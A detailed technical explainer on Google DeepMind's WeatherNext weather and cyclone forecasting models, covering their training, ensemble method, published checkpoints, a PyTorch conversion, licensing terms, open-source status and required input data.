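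The program then averages the error over the globe, counting some variables more heavily than others. The factor is 10 for the probability of a storm, its wind speed and its central pressure, because storms occupy so little of the map, and 0.5 for geopotential. JAX can work out how to adjust the network's weights to reduce the total. Together with the published weights, this would be enough for a user to fine-tune the model by continuing its training on new data.

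Training from scratch is much harder. Google DeepMind trained each network in six stages, with about 575,000 updates to the weights, 400,000 of them in the first stage on a 1-degree grid. Later stages moved to the 0.25-degree grid, briefly trained the cyclone output on its own, and finally trained the whole network on forecasts of up to eight steps. Each network takes 560 TPU-days to train, so a full set of four for a single cut-off year takes 2,240 TPU-days. Few weather agencies could run this much training, even with the promised pipeline.

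### The PyTorch version on Hugging Face

Many researchers use PyTorch, a different machine-learning library, and cannot easily combine JAX code with their own programs. A Hugging Face user called kashif converted WeatherNext 2, WeatherNext Cyclones and the mini version to PyTorch for them, including the checkpoints for earlier cut-off years. The converted models work with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. Transformers did not yet officially support WeatherNext when kashif published the instructions, so users had to install a modified copy.

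The conversion gives users all 16 cyclone grids but leaves out the tracker that turns them into storm tracks, which they need to get from Google DeepMind's repository. They could instead apply TempestExtremes, a public program that finds cyclones from physical signs such as low air pressure, to the ordinary weather fields. In the researchers' comparison, this reduced accuracy slightly for the tracks and more for the intensity forecasts.

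To check WeatherNext Cyclones, kashif ran a single six-hour step from the HRES analysis for 00:00 UTC on 7 October 2024 and compared the result with the analysis for 06:00. The table also gives the error of a "persistence" forecast, which assumes the weather does not change. The figures for the mini version come from the same test on a 1-degree grid, described on Hugging Face's *WeatherNext 2 Mini* page.

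| Variable | WeatherNext Cyclones | Persistence | Mini | Persistence at 1° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 2 m (K) | 0.796 | 2.622 | 0.785 | 2.620 |
| Temperature at 500 hPa (K) | 0.324 | 1.198 | 0.414 | 1.197 |
| Geopotential at 500 hPa (m²/s²) | 25.4 | 224.5 | 31.7 | 224.5 |

These errors are far below those of persistence, so the converted networks clearly work. But kashif rightly calls this a "smoke test", a quick check that nothing is badly broken, because it covers one step on one date and does not score the cyclone grids. The version of WeatherNext Cyclones in the test was also trained on data up to the end of 2024, which includes the test date, so its results are weak evidence of its accuracy on new weather. This does not affect the mini version, whose training data ended in 2023.

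For WeatherNext 2, kashif could not run the same test because the model needs winds at 100 metres as input, and Google's public sample data do not include them. According to the converted model's page, kashif confirmed only that all 488 blocks of weights had a place in the new network, with none missing or left over. This check would not detect a swap between two blocks of the same shape, but such a swap is unlikely because WeatherNext Cyclones has the same architecture and its conversion passed the forecast test.

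A stricter test would be to give the original and converted networks the same starting state and the same 32 random numbers, then compare their forecasts point by point. Using the same seed would not be enough, because JAX and PyTorch generate different random numbers from it. Anyone with both versions installed could run this test, because the converted version lets users supply the numbers themselves.

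## The model weights published on 6 August 2026

The release includes at least 18 checkpoints: four for WeatherNext 2, twelve for WeatherNext Cyclones and two for WeatherNext 2-mini. Each can make forecasts without the others.

| Model | Grid | Parameters per network | Cut-off year | Networks | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.25° | 183.8 million | 2024 | 4 | General forecasts, including wind at 100 m |
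| WeatherNext Cyclones | 0.25° | 183.8 million | 2024 | 4 | Live forecasts in the 2025 season |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 0.25° | 183.8 million | 2023 | 4 | Reproducing the paper's results for 2024 |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 0.25° | 183.8 million | 2022 | 4 | Reproducing the paper's results for 2023 |
| WeatherNext 2-mini | 1° | 56.7 million | 2023 | 1 | Demonstration, and tests on 2024 or later |
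| WeatherNext 2-mini | 1° | 56.7 million | 2022 | 1 | Demonstration, and tests on 2023 or later |

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. The counts of networks come from kashif, who matched each converted network on Hugging Face to one of Google's original files. Google's developer guide lists the same kinds of model but not the number of checkpoints, and refers readers to the repository's README for details. Google may have published other networks that kashif did not convert.

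The file names include the training-data cut-off. `WeatherNextCyclones_<2024_model1`, for example, is the first of the four networks that Google trained only on data from before 2024.

### Why there are several cut-off years

The different cut-off years let users repeat the paper's tests on storms that the networks did not see in training. The training data for the 2024 cut-off include the weather around Hurricane Milton, which struck Florida in October 2024, and the storm's record in IBTrACS, so an accurate forecast of Milton from those networks might partly reflect memorisation. A fair test on Milton requires the 2023 cut-off. The 2024 cut-off is fair for Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025. The converted version loads the 2024 cut-off by default, so users could easily test it on Milton with the wrong networks.

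Two referees asked Alet and colleagues why they had retrained the model for every test year. Yearly retraining is closer to real use, because a forecasting centre would want a model trained on all the data up to the start of the season, although a single set of networks with a 2022 cut-off would also have tested all three years fairly.

In their 2025 paper, Alet and colleagues compared versions of the network on 2022 data, then froze the design and training method before testing on 2023 data. This was to avoid choosing a design that happened to suit the test year.

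The versions with different cut-offs share most of their training data. All use ERA5 data from 1979 to January 2018, and only the more recent HRES analyses and storm records vary. The HRES data start in 2016, so the version with the 2022 cut-off uses seven years of them and the version with the 2024 cut-off uses nine.

None of the listed checkpoints can be fairly tested on weather from 2022 or earlier. WeatherNext 2 has only the 2024 cut-off, so its fair test period starts in January 2025. By December 2026, a wind-farm operator could check the model's 100-metre wind forecasts against less than two years of weather.

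### From the grid to the mesh and back

WeatherNext does most of its computation on a mesh because a latitude-longitude grid covers the globe unevenly. Every row of the 0.25-degree grid has 1,440 points, so the points get closer together towards the poles, and those in the last row are all in the same place. The mesh points are roughly 120 km apart everywhere, and there is one for about every 25 grid points.

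The network describes the atmosphere at each mesh point with 768 numbers, whose meaning it learns in training. The encoder therefore condenses more than 170 million numbers from the two starting states into about 31 million, using about 1.6 million links from the grid to the mesh.

In each of the transformer's 24 layers, a mesh point takes in information from other points up to nearly 4,000 km away. The network calculates how much each of these points should count in six different ways in parallel. A point near Jamaica can draw on conditions as far away as Canada in one layer, and information can reach the other side of the world in about six layers.

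In the step from the mesh back to the grid, each grid point receives information from the three corners of the mesh triangle around it, for a total of about 3.1 million links.

The network uses the same 183.8 million parameters everywhere on Earth, although it receives each point's latitude, longitude and surface height as input. Training on storms in one ocean can therefore improve forecasts in another where records are poorer. Referee #3 asked whether the network might also apply patterns from the well-recorded North Atlantic where they do not hold. In the *Nature* supplement, Alet and colleagues report fairly uniform gains over ECMWF's ensemble in every ocean basin. This is reassuring, but storm records outside US waters are less reliable, so they are a weaker check on the forecasts.

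### How 32 random numbers produce one coherent forecast

The 32 random numbers that make ensemble members differ come from a bell curve centred on zero. Because they change the network's normalisation layers, the effect is the same as using slightly different weights for each draw:

weights used = central weights + Δ × random numbers

The table of numbers Δ, which the network also learns, determines how far each random number shifts each weight. If all 32 random numbers were zero, the central weights would not change.

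This method is important because the network's training score checks each place separately. For example, two neighbouring towns might have a 50% chance of both getting rain from a front and a 50% chance of both staying dry. A model that drew the weather separately for each town could give the correct 50% chance for both and get a perfect score, but half of its forecasts would show rain in only one town, which never happens. It would therefore underestimate the chance of a flood on a river that collects rain from both towns.

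In WeatherNext, the same 32 numbers affect both towns. An ensemble member has about 87 million output values, but for a given starting state it can vary in only 32 independent ways. Alet and colleagues suggest that the easiest way for the network to get every place right under this restriction is to learn how places vary together. They call this speculation and say it isn't guaranteed.

Referee #1 raised the same concern, asking whether a model could be accurate at each point and still produce physically unrealistic weather maps. The evidence so far is good:

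- Alet and colleagues scored averages and maximums over areas between 120 and 3,828 km across. Compared with GenCast, the error of the 2025 research version was 8.7% lower for area averages and 7.5% lower for area maximums.
- They also calculated wind speed from its separate eastward and northward parts, which is accurate only if the two parts fit together. The error was about 10% lower than GenCast's at short range, though the advantage shrank to 1–2% at longer range.
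- The forecasts kept a realistic amount of fine detail for 15 days, whereas a model that blurs its forecasts loses it.

The method leaves a faint honeycomb pattern in some maps, especially those of humidity high in the atmosphere. The pattern follows the mesh and does not represent real weather. The researchers suspect that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few and make nearby points vary together more than they should.

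### How draws and networks combine into an ensemble

Each ensemble member uses the same network for the whole forecast but draws new random numbers at every step, so a 15-day member uses 1,920 random numbers in total. A user who wants 16 members can make four with each of the four networks.

The random numbers represent uncertainty that the starting data cannot resolve, such as how clouds too small for the grid will behave. The four networks represent a second kind of uncertainty, which arises because training on limited data can produce several equally plausible sets of weights. If all four agree on a storm's track, the forecast is less likely to depend on a quirk of one network.

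All of WeatherNext's ensemble members start from the same two analyses, while ECMWF's ensemble also varies the starting state to allow for errors in it. WeatherNext has to represent uncertainty about the starting state through its random numbers and networks, and it appears to do so quite well. Alet and colleagues found that the spread between the 2025 version's members closely matched the size of its errors from the first day to the fifteenth.

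Users who follow the basic instructions for the converted models load only the first of the four networks. They can still produce any number of members with it, but the ensemble will not show where the four networks' forecasts differ. The instructions also cover loading the others one at a time and giving each member its own random seed. With this method, the first ten members of a 50-member forecast are identical to those of a ten-member forecast, so a user can enlarge an ensemble without starting again.

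### The training objective

The fair continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Google used to train the networks, also works for more than two forecasts. For N forecasts x₁ to x_N and the true value y, it is:

fair CRPS = (1/N) × Σ|xₙ − y| − 1/(2N(N − 1)) × Σ|xₙ − xₘ|

The second sum counts every pair of forecasts twice. Lower scores are better.

Google used two forecasts in training, which is the minimum because the formula would divide by zero with only one. More forecasts would give a steadier score but need more computing.

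The ordinary CRPS divides the second sum by 2N² instead, which makes little difference for an ensemble of 50 but halves the reward for variety when there are only two forecasts. Suppose a town has a 25% chance of 4 mm of rain and otherwise stays dry. One network always forecasts dry weather, while the other correctly forecasts 4 mm a quarter of the time. On average, they would score as follows:

| | Always dry | Rain in 25% of forecasts |
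|---|---|---|
| Distance from the truth | 1 mm | 1.5 mm |
| Difference between the two forecasts | 0 mm | 1.5 mm |
| Fair CRPS | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1.5 − ½ × 1.5 = 0.75 |
| Ordinary CRPS | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1.5 − ¼ × 1.5 = 1.125 |

The fair version gives the better score to the network with the correct probability, while the ordinary version gives it to the one that never forecasts rain. Training on the ordinary version with only two forecasts at a time would teach the network to ignore less likely events, such as a hurricane intensifying rapidly.

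The fair formula assumes that the forecasts are independent draws, which is not true of a full ensemble that takes an equal number of members from each network. Alet and colleagues therefore used the ordinary version to score their 56-member weather ensembles in 2025, and a comparison with their results needs the same version.

### The six training stages

Google trained the large WeatherNext Cyclones networks in six stages, which Alet and colleagues list in the supplement:

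| Stage | Updates to the weights | Grid | Forecast step | What Google trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 1° | 12 hours | Everything except the cyclone output, on ERA5 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1° | 6 hours | The same |
| 3 | 32,000 | 0.25° | 6 hours | The same |
| 4 | 5,000 | 0.25° | 6 hours | The cyclone output only |
| 5 | 20,000 | 0.25° | 6 hours | The whole network |
| 6 | 18,000 | 0.25° | 6 hours | The whole network, on the HRES analysis and on forecasts of one to eight steps |

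About 87% of the updates took place on the 1-degree grid, which has a sixteenth as many points as the finer grid and requires much less computation. Google could reuse the weights on the finer grid because they are not tied to particular locations. For stage 3, Google split each mesh triangle into four, which increased the mesh from 10,242 points to 40,962. Each mesh point then received information from about four times as many grid points, so the researchers divided the total by four to keep it on the same scale.

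The supplement is inconsistent about when the storm records enter the training. A caption places them in stage 3, but that stage leaves the cyclone output untrained, and elsewhere the researchers describe stage 4 as a warm-up for that output. The storm records therefore probably made no difference before stage 4. The warm-up presumably prevents the new output's large early errors from disturbing a network that already forecasts the weather well.

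In stage 6, Google made the updates much smaller and gradually lengthened the forecasts. It used 8,000 updates for one-step forecasts, 4,000 for two-step forecasts and 1,000 for each length from three to eight steps. The longest training forecast covers 48 hours, so the network has to apply what it learned from two-day forecasts repeatedly to reach day 15. Alet and colleagues found this multi-step training helpful but not essential.

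Training on storm records had little effect on the ordinary weather forecasts. To isolate this effect, the researchers applied the same conventional tracker to forecasts from networks trained with and without those records. The training slightly improved track forecasts about five to seven days ahead but made almost no difference to intensity forecasts.

Anyone who retrains or fine-tunes a network should check that it stays stable over long forecasts. In the 2025 work, one network became unstable in some forecasts, although Google had trained it like the others except for its random starting point. The researchers noticed the problem when they examined the amount of fine detail in its forecasts for 2022, and they trained a replacement.

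### Choosing between WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones

Both models produce general weather forecasts and cyclone grids, so the choice between them depends on a few differences:

| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherNext Cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Wind at 100 m | Input and output | Neither |
| First used live | October 2025 | June 2025 |
| Cut-off years | 2024 | 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Storm results in the *Nature* paper | No | Yes |

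Google DeepMind calls WeatherNext 2 a later update. It suits wind-power forecasting because it forecasts wind at 100 metres, close to the height of many turbines. Users of WeatherNext Cyclones would have to estimate this wind from other levels. Researchers need WeatherNext Cyclones to reproduce the published storm results or test the model on data from 2023 and 2024.

WeatherNext Cyclones is also strong at general weather forecasting. Alet and colleagues compared its 2023 forecasts with those of ECMWF's ensemble across many combinations of weather variable, height and forecast length. WeatherNext Cyclones had the lower error in 99.2% of these combinations, with an average improvement of 10.8%.

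The published WeatherNext 2 is probably about as accurate as the 2025 research version, which had a 2022 cut-off, no 100-metre winds and no cyclone output. The researchers found that including 100-metre winds changed the other variables very little. But neither paper reports scores for the four networks Google published, and Google's claim that WeatherNext 2 beats its predecessor on 99.9% of targets matches the result for the research version. A weather agency that plans to rely on WeatherNext 2 would therefore be wise to test it first on data from 2025 and 2026.

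### How good WeatherNext 2-mini is

WeatherNext 2-mini is smaller than the main models. It has 56.7 million parameters, a mesh of 10,242 points, 16 transformer layers instead of 24, and 512 numbers at each mesh point instead of 768. Google skipped the third training stage and ran the later ones on the 1-degree grid.

Each cut-off has only one mini network, so the mini version's ensemble members differ only in their random numbers. The mini version probably does not handle 100-metre winds, since kashif ran it on Hugging Face with Google's public sample data, which lack them.

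Google DeepMind's announcement credits the smaller, coarse-resolution model with "great performance", while the paper's supplement says it "does not reflect the skill of the larger, higher resolution, model". The two statements are compatible, because the announcement praises the model's performance for such a coarse resolution and the supplement compares it with the full version.

In the tests on storms, Alet and colleagues found the mini version less accurate than WeatherNext Cyclones but mostly more accurate than GenCast, ECMWF's ensemble and HAFS-A. This held for track, intensity and the extent of winds of at least 34 knots (63 km/h).

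The mini version's advantage over GenCast cannot come from size or resolution, because GenCast has almost the same number of parameters, the same number of layers and a grid with 16 times as many points. The mini version's training on storm records and its shorter forecast step are more likely explanations, although the researchers did not test them separately for this model.

The mini version gives less reliable probabilities for the first days of a forecast. Its members differ more than its errors justify, which makes its probabilities of rapid intensification less reliable. Alet and colleagues attribute this to the coarse starting data, which leave more doubt about a storm's initial state. The mini version is good enough for learning the software, testing a data pipeline or trying a research idea. For decisions about a real storm, a user should run the full model and follow the official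 warnings.

### Whether the published weights can make hourly forecasts

The published weights cannot produce hourly forecasts directly. When Google launched WeatherNext 2 in November 2025, it advertised a "resolution up to 1-hour", but every network in the checkpoint table moves the weather forward by six hours at a time. The networks learned only the change over the full six hours, so a user cannot run them for a single hour.

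The hourly forecasts come from a separate model. Google's specification for the hosted service lists additional training data, labelled HRES-fc1to5, for a "1hr model". The label appears to mean the first five hours of each ECMWF high-resolution forecast. Google would need those hours because the HRES analysis exists only every six hours. The developer guide to the open models does not list an hourly version.

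Even the hosted service provides only 13 variables at hourly intervals. They include temperature at two metres, sea-level pressure, and wind at 10 and 100 metres, but not rainfall or humidity.

Users of the published weights can estimate values for the missing hours by interpolating between the known ones. Open-Meteo, a weather data service, does this with Google's six-hourly WeatherNext 2 forecasts. For rainfall, it divides each six-hour total among the six hours.

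Interpolation is adequate for slow changes but can miss short events. If the wind is 20 knots at both 12:00 and 18:00, a straight line between them gives 20 knots at 15:00, even if a squall brings 40. Interpolation can also miss a hurricane's peak if it falls between two steps. A group that needs real hourly detail would have to train its own hourly model or use Google's hosted one.

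## The licences and what they permit

Google released the WeatherNext code under the Apache License 2.0 and the weights under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence (CC BY 4.0). Both allow commercial use, so a company can build a paid product on the models without asking Google. The original licence on the GraphCast and GenCast weights did not allow this.

### Which licence covers the weights

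Google's developer guide puts the notebooks and "the associated code" under Apache 2.0 and "all other materials" under CC BY 4.0. The weights are data files, so they fall under CC BY 4.0. On its terms page, Google likewise applies CC BY 4.0 to the "non-code assets" of its pretrained models. On Hugging Face, kashif also lists the weights under CC BY 4.0, and *Google DeepMind open sources WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones* (van Weelie, 2026) gives the same licence.

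Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources WeatherNext AI Cyclone Forecasting Model* (2026) wrongly puts both the code and the weights under Apache 2.0. The mistake is easy to make because code-hosting sites usually show one licence label for a whole repository. In February 2026, Ecosyste.ms' index entry *GraphCast* labelled the older repository "apache-2.0", although the README in the same entry put the weights under a non-commercial licence. A company that relied on the label could have broken the terms on GraphCast's weights. The mistake matters less for WeatherNext, but its two licences still differ on patents and on how to give credit.

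### What each licence allows and requires

The third column of this table is the Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike licence, which Google DeepMind first chose for the older weights.

| | Apache 2.0 | CC BY 4.0 | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | WeatherNext code and notebooks | WeatherNext weights | GraphCast and GenCast weights, as first released |
| Commercial use | Yes | Yes | No |
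| Changing and sharing | Yes | Yes | Yes, for non-commercial purposes |
| Duties when sharing | Include the licence and keep existing notices | Credit the source, keep its notices and link to the licence | The same as CC BY 4.0 |
| Notice of changes | In every changed file | A general statement | A general statement |
| Terms for a modified version | The user's choice, if the duties above are met | The user's choice, if the credit remains | The same licence or a compatible one |
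| Patent licence | Yes | No | No |
| Warranty | None | None | None |

Users must give credit and mention changes only if they share the material. A weather agency that runs the weights on its own computers does not have to credit anyone. If it fine-tunes them and publishes the result, it would normally be enough to include a link to the licence, any notices that came with the weights, and a sentence such as "We trained Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones (CC BY 4.0) further on Caribbean wind records".

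Someone who passes on the original weights may charge for them, but may not add contract terms or technical locks that take away the rights CC BY 4.0 grants. Users also may not suggest that Google endorses them or their product.

Apache 2.0 includes a licence to any Google patents that the code would otherwise infringe. A user who sues anyone, claiming that the code infringes a patent, loses this licence. CC BY 4.0 excludes patents, so a company that runs the weights with code it wrote from scratch gets no patent licence under either. This matters only if Google holds a patent on the method.

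Copyright may not protect model weights, because a computer, not a person, produces them. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* leaves the question to the courts. In a country where neither copyright nor similar rights cover the weights, users would not need Google's permission to copy them, and Google might not be able to enforce the duty to give credit. A commercial user has little reason to test this, because giving credit takes almost no effort.

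Google cannot withdraw either licence from people who follow its terms, even if it later removes the files. A user who breaks CC BY 4.0 automatically loses the rights it grants, but regains them by fixing the problem within 30 days of discovering it. Both licences apply worldwide, so people in Japan, South Korea and Indonesia, whom Google excluded from its recent forecast data, can use the weights. Sanctions and export laws still apply to users elsewhere.

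### An insurer that sells forecasts

Suppose an insurer downloads WeatherNext Cyclones, trains it further on wind measurements from its customers' buildings in Florida, and sells hotels a daily forecast of storm damage. Under CC BY 4.0 and Apache 2.0, the insurer can:

- fine-tune the weights without telling Google
- keep the new weights and its customers' data secret
- charge any price for the forecasts
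- sell the fine-tuned weights to another insurer, as long as it credits Google DeepMind, mentions the changes and meets the other sharing conditions.

The insurer probably does not have to credit Google DeepMind on the forecasts. CC BY 4.0 has no special rule for a model's output, and a table of expected wind speeds does not reproduce the weights. Crediting Google DeepMind in the product's documentation would remove most of the doubt. If the forecasts start from ECMWF data, the insurer also has to follow the terms for that data.

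GraphCast's original licence allowed copying, adapting and sharing the weights only for non-commercial purposes, so the insurer would have breached it by fine-tuning them for a planned product, even before the first sale. Using the forecasts only within the company would also have been a breach if their main purpose was to set premiums. The insurer would have needed separate permission from Google DeepMind or a different model.

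ShareAlike, the other added condition, applies only when adapted material is shared. The insurer could have kept its fine-tuned weights private. If it had given them to a university, it would have had to use the same licence or a compatible one, and the university could not have sold forecasts from them either.

One example is *graphcast_amse*, a fine-tuned version of GraphCast_operational that csubich released on Hugging Face. It aims to reduce the "double penalty", in which a model that slightly misplaces a storm is penalised once for predicting it in the wrong place and again for missing it in the right one. This penalty leads models to blur their forecasts. A private forecasting company might well want the improvement, but the original licence required csubich to release the new weights under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which prohibits commercial use.

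If the insurer used Google's hosted service instead, the terms would also forbid it from using the model or its forecasts to develop a competing product. The licences on the downloaded weights contain no such ban.

### Did Google relicense the older weights?

Google has relicensed the GraphCast and GenCast weights, according to its terms page, which applies the same two licences to WeatherNext 2, WeatherNext Gen (GenCast) and WeatherNext Graph (GraphCast). The developer guide supports this, because its licence section makes no exception for the older models in the new repository.

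Google changed the terms between February and August 2026. The README still had the non-commercial licence when Ecosyste.ms collected a copy in early February, and Google's guide had the new terms by 12 August. Van Weelie presents the commercial licence as an advantage of WeatherNext over GraphCast and GenCast. That was true of the original releases but is no longer true under Google's current terms.

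Copies of the older README still carry the non-commercial notice, so users may find the same weights under either licence. An owner can offer the same file under two licences, and the user may then choose between them. However, Google's licence notice does not list the seven older checkpoints individually. A company that wants to use one commercially should download it through the new repository and save a dated copy of the notice, or ask Google about that file.

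Google's decision does not automatically change the licence terms of models that other people built on the older weights. The changes in graphcast_amse belong to csubich or whoever else made them, and only their owner can allow their commercial use. A company could instead start from Google's relicensed GraphCast weights and repeat the fine-tuning itself.

### Third-party data and acknowledgements

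Google's licences cover only what Google has the right to license. In the older README, Google DeepMind warned that separate terms might apply to the ERA5 and HRES data and told users to check them. The same caution makes sense for WeatherNext, because every forecast starts from outside data.

The converted models on Hugging Face come with these acknowledgements:

| Source | What the acknowledgement covers |
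|---|---|
| ECMWF | Data and products that Google modified, with a copyright statement for the HRES data and a link to CC BY 4.0 |
| Copernicus Climate Change Service, the EU programme behind ERA5 | Modified information from 2023 |
| IBTrACS | NOAA's storm records, which Google first accessed on 1 December 2022 |

The notices also state that neither ECMWF nor the European Commission is responsible for any use of the Copernicus information. ECMWF separately excludes liability if its data contain errors or are unavailable.

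Anyone who republishes the weights should keep these notices, because CC BY 4.0 requires users to retain the copyright notices and disclaimers that come with the material, and the ECMWF data have their own attribution terms. kashif's pages include the IBTrACS notice with WeatherNext Cyclones and the mini version but not with WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 also produces cyclone grids, so a careful user would include the notice with all three.

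### No warranty and no official warnings

Google provides both the code and the weights "as is", without a warranty. If a bug makes the insurer's forecast miss a hurricane, the insurer generally cannot recover its losses from Google, although some countries' laws limit such disclaimers. The insurer's customers may still have a claim against the insurer, because Google's disclaimer does not govern its contracts with them.

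Van Weelie reports that WeatherNext, like the older models, is "not an officially supported Google product". Google gives an email address for questions but does not promise to fix faults or keep the code working with new versions of other software. An agency that depends on the model would need its own staff to maintain it.

On its terms page, Google describes WeatherNext as an experimental system whose predictions are not official forecasts, watches or warnings. It tells people never to rely on WeatherNext alone to protect life and property, and to defer to local authorities and national weather services. In its announcement, Google DeepMind lists operational forecasting among the uses it hopes for. An agency can use WeatherNext this way and still follow the terms page if its forecasters treat the model as one source among several and take responsibility for the warnings they issue.

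The warning about official forecasts is not a condition of either licence. Apache 2.0 and CC BY 4.0 let a website publish hurricane forecasts from the models, including ones that differ from the National Hurricane Center's. Neither licence overrides national laws on who may issue weather warnings, or laws against misleading customers.

### The disclaimer about government agencies

In the older README, Google DeepMind also stated that GraphCast, GenCast and their outputs "have not been produced in collaboration with" any government meteorological agency. On Hugging Face, kashif repeats a shorter form of this statement for WeatherNext Cyclones. It also appears on Hugging Face's page for the mini version, but not on the page for WeatherNext 2.

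Judging from these pages, Google DeepMind seems to have kept the sentence in its new README, but kashif may have taken it from the older one. Google's developer guide and terms page do not include the sentence.

The sentence misdescribes how Google developed WeatherNext Cyclones. Staff of the National Hurricane Center and the UK Met Office co-wrote the *Nature* paper, and Google DeepMind thanks both agencies as "collaborators". The older disclaimer also stated that the models were not based on data published by a government agency. That could not be true of a model trained on IBTrACS, which NOAA publishes. kashif's version omits this statement.

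The sentence makes more sense for forecasts that outsiders produce. If the insurer runs the weights itself, the National Hurricane Center has neither helped to make the forecast nor checked it. The statement that no agency has endorsed the model is also compatible with the paper, since scientists can publish research on a model without their agency approving every later use. A more accurate disclaimer would acknowledge the research collaboration and state that no agency has approved forecasts from other people's copies. The insurer could then mention the agency's part in the paper, but could not imply that the agency endorses its product.

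### Is WeatherNext "open source"?

Google DeepMind says it is "open sourcing" the models, and Google describes their licences as "permissive open source licenses". The published code is clearly open source, because its Apache 2.0 licence is approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. Whether the trained models are also open source is more debatable.

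The OSI has a separate definition for AI, because people cannot read or edit weights as they can ordinary source code. Under version 1.0, everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system:

| OSI requirement | WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones |
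|---|---|
| Parameters on terms that allow use, study, modification and sharing | CC BY 4.0 allows all four |
| Complete code for running the system | Google published it |
| Complete code for training the system and processing its data | Google does not list training code among the contents |
| Detailed information about the training data | The papers name the datasets and years and describe the main processing steps |

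The main argument for calling WeatherNext open source is that anyone can inspect the weights, change them, and sell or give away the result, and Google does not restrict the type of user or purpose. The raw training data are not an obstacle, because the OSI accepts that developers cannot always share their data. It asks them to describe the data in detail and say where others can get what is available. WeatherNext's main training sources are well-known weather archives, so a skilled group could probably assemble a similar dataset.

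The argument against calling the release open source is that it appears to lack complete training code. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) applies the same requirements to a whole system, a model or a set of weights, so Google cannot meet the definition by calling only the weights open source. The OSI explains in its FAQ that it asks for training code, but not for compilers (the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run), because compilers follow common standards and methods of training AI do not. Even the "minimal training pipeline" that the researchers promised *Nature*'s referees might fall short, because the OSI asks for the complete code, including the settings.

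Other critics want a stricter test than the OSI's. They argue that a system is transparent and reproducible only if others have full access to its training data. The OSI replies that this would limit open-source AI to the few fields where developers can legally share all their training data, and would exclude much of medicine.

The OSI does not certify individual models, so it is unlikely to rule on WeatherNext. When volunteers tested its definition, Google's language model T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral were among those that failed, because they lacked required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both. WeatherNext's legal terms are suitable, so any failure would come from missing components.

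Based on the published list of contents, WeatherNext is best described as an open-weight model with open-source code, rather than a fully open-source model. The distinction hardly matters to an insurer, which can use and sell what it builds either way. It matters more to a weather agency that wants to retrain the model from scratch on different data, because the agency may have to write some of the training code itself.

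## The input data a user must supply

Google supplies sample data for trying out the models. Users have to find about 0.7 GB of recent weather data themselves to run a live forecast, and they need about 24 TB to train from scratch.

### Sample data for a demonstration

Google keeps the sample data in the same cloud storage folder as the weights. The samples probably cover the start time of the Hurricane Milton forecast in the *Nature* paper, because kashif's test of the converted WeatherNext Cyclones started at the same time, 00:00 UTC on 7 October 2024.

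Users also need normalisation statistics, which put all the variables on a comparable scale:

scaled value = (value − average) ÷ standard deviation

Normalisation subtracts a variable's average and divides the result by its standard deviation. If the average were 250 K and the standard deviation 12 K, a temperature of 262 K would become 1. Google DeepMind supplied the averages and standard deviations with GraphCast and GenCast, and kashif's converted models include them for WeatherNext. Users should keep these supplied statistics even when they bring their own weather data. Statistics recalculated from a single cold day would turn 262 K into a different number from the one used in training.

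The samples appear to be incomplete for the full WeatherNext 2. According to one developer, kashif, they lack the 100-metre winds that the model takes as input, though Google may have added files since. If the winds are still missing, a user would have to add them from another source, such as ERA5, to try the full model. The samples appear to be sufficient for WeatherNext Cyclones, which does not use these winds.

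### The inputs for a live forecast

WeatherNext needs the following data, which Alet and colleagues list in the supplement. The last column shows what ECMWF offered free of charge in November 2026.

| Input | Number of fields | In ECMWF's free data? |
|---|---|---|
| Geopotential, temperature, specific humidity, vertical velocity, eastward wind and northward wind, each at 13 pressure levels | 78 | Yes |
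| Temperature at 2 m | 1 | Yes |
| Eastward and northward wind at 10 m | 2 | Yes |
| Sea-level pressure | 1 | Yes |
| Sea surface temperature | 1 | No |
| Eastward and northward wind at 100 m (WeatherNext 2 only) | 2 | Yes |
| Surface height and land-sea mask | 2 fixed maps | Yes |
| Latitude and longitude | 2 fixed maps | Not needed: they follow from the grid |
| Time of day and time of year | Calendar data | Not needed: the program calculates them |

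The 13 levels are 50, 100, 150, 200, 250, 300, 400, 500, 600, 700, 850, 925 and 1,000 hPa. The 50 hPa level is about 20 km up, and the 1,000 hPa level is close to sea level.

WeatherNext Cyclones uses 83 weather fields at each of two times, six hours apart. The 0.25-degree grid has 721 rows of 1,440 points:

83 fields × 2 times × 721 × 1,440 points ≈ 172 million numbers

This comes to about 0.69 GB at four bytes per number. WeatherNext 2 needs about 0.71 GB because it uses two extra wind fields. The mini version uses a 1-degree grid of 181 by 360 points and needs about 43 MB. All ensemble members start from the same two analyses, so a 1,000-member forecast needs the same input data as a single-member forecast.

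Some details are easy to get wrong when preparing the data:

- **Geopotential:** The model needs geopotential, in m²/s², but ECMWF also publishes geopotential height, in metres. The first is about 9.8 times the second, so a user who confuses them will give the model an impossible atmosphere.
- **Sea temperature over land:** ERA5 leaves these points blank, while the HRES data contain a placeholder. Google replaced both with the lowest sea surface temperature in a sample of ERA5, and users need to do the same.
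- **Date and time:** In kashif's example, the user enters the time of the first prediction, not the time of the latest analysis. For a forecast that starts at 00:00, this is 06:00.

### Why the forecast should start from the HRES analysis

ERA5 has the same variables as the HRES analysis and can be put on the same grid, so the program would accept it. But ERA5 is not available in real time, and ECMWF produces the two datasets differently.

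For ERA5, ECMWF uses a 2016 version of its weather model and processes observations in 12-hour blocks. One block runs from 21:00 to 09:00, so the analysis for midnight can use observations made up to nine hours later. The HRES analysis uses ECMWF's latest model and only includes observations made within three hours of the analysis time that arrived early enough for the live forecast.

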